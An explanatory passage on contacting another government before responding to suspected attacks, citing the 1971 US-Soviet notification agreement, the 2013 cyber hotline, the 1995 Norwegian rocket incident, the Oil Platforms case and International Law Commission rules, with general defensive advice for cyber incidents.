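Governments have set up channels for such contact. In 1971 the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to notify each other immediately if their missile-warning systems detected unidentified objects or showed signs of interference, if either could create a risk of nuclear war. In 2013 the United States and Russia agreed to set up a direct telephone line for cyber incidents. These channels help only if the message reaches the people making the judgement. In 1995 Norway had told Russia about its research rocket, but the information did not reach the radar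 crews.

Contacting the other side before responding can also matter in law. In the Oil Platforms case, the United States had complained repeatedly to Iran about mines and attacks on shipping, but there was no evidence that it had complained about military activity on the platforms. The judges took this as a sign that the United States had not seen attacking the platforms as necessary. The International Law Commission's rules also generally require a state to call on the other side to stop before taking countermeasures, except in urgent cases.

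Calling another government about a suspected intrusion can alert a real intruder, who may then destroy evidence, and a hostile government can use the conversation to gain time. Defenders should save the records and contain the intrusion before calling, use a channel the intruder cannot read, and set a deadline for the answer. An air-defence operator with 45 seconds to decide has no time for any of this, so the crew must have flight schedules and launch notices beforehand.
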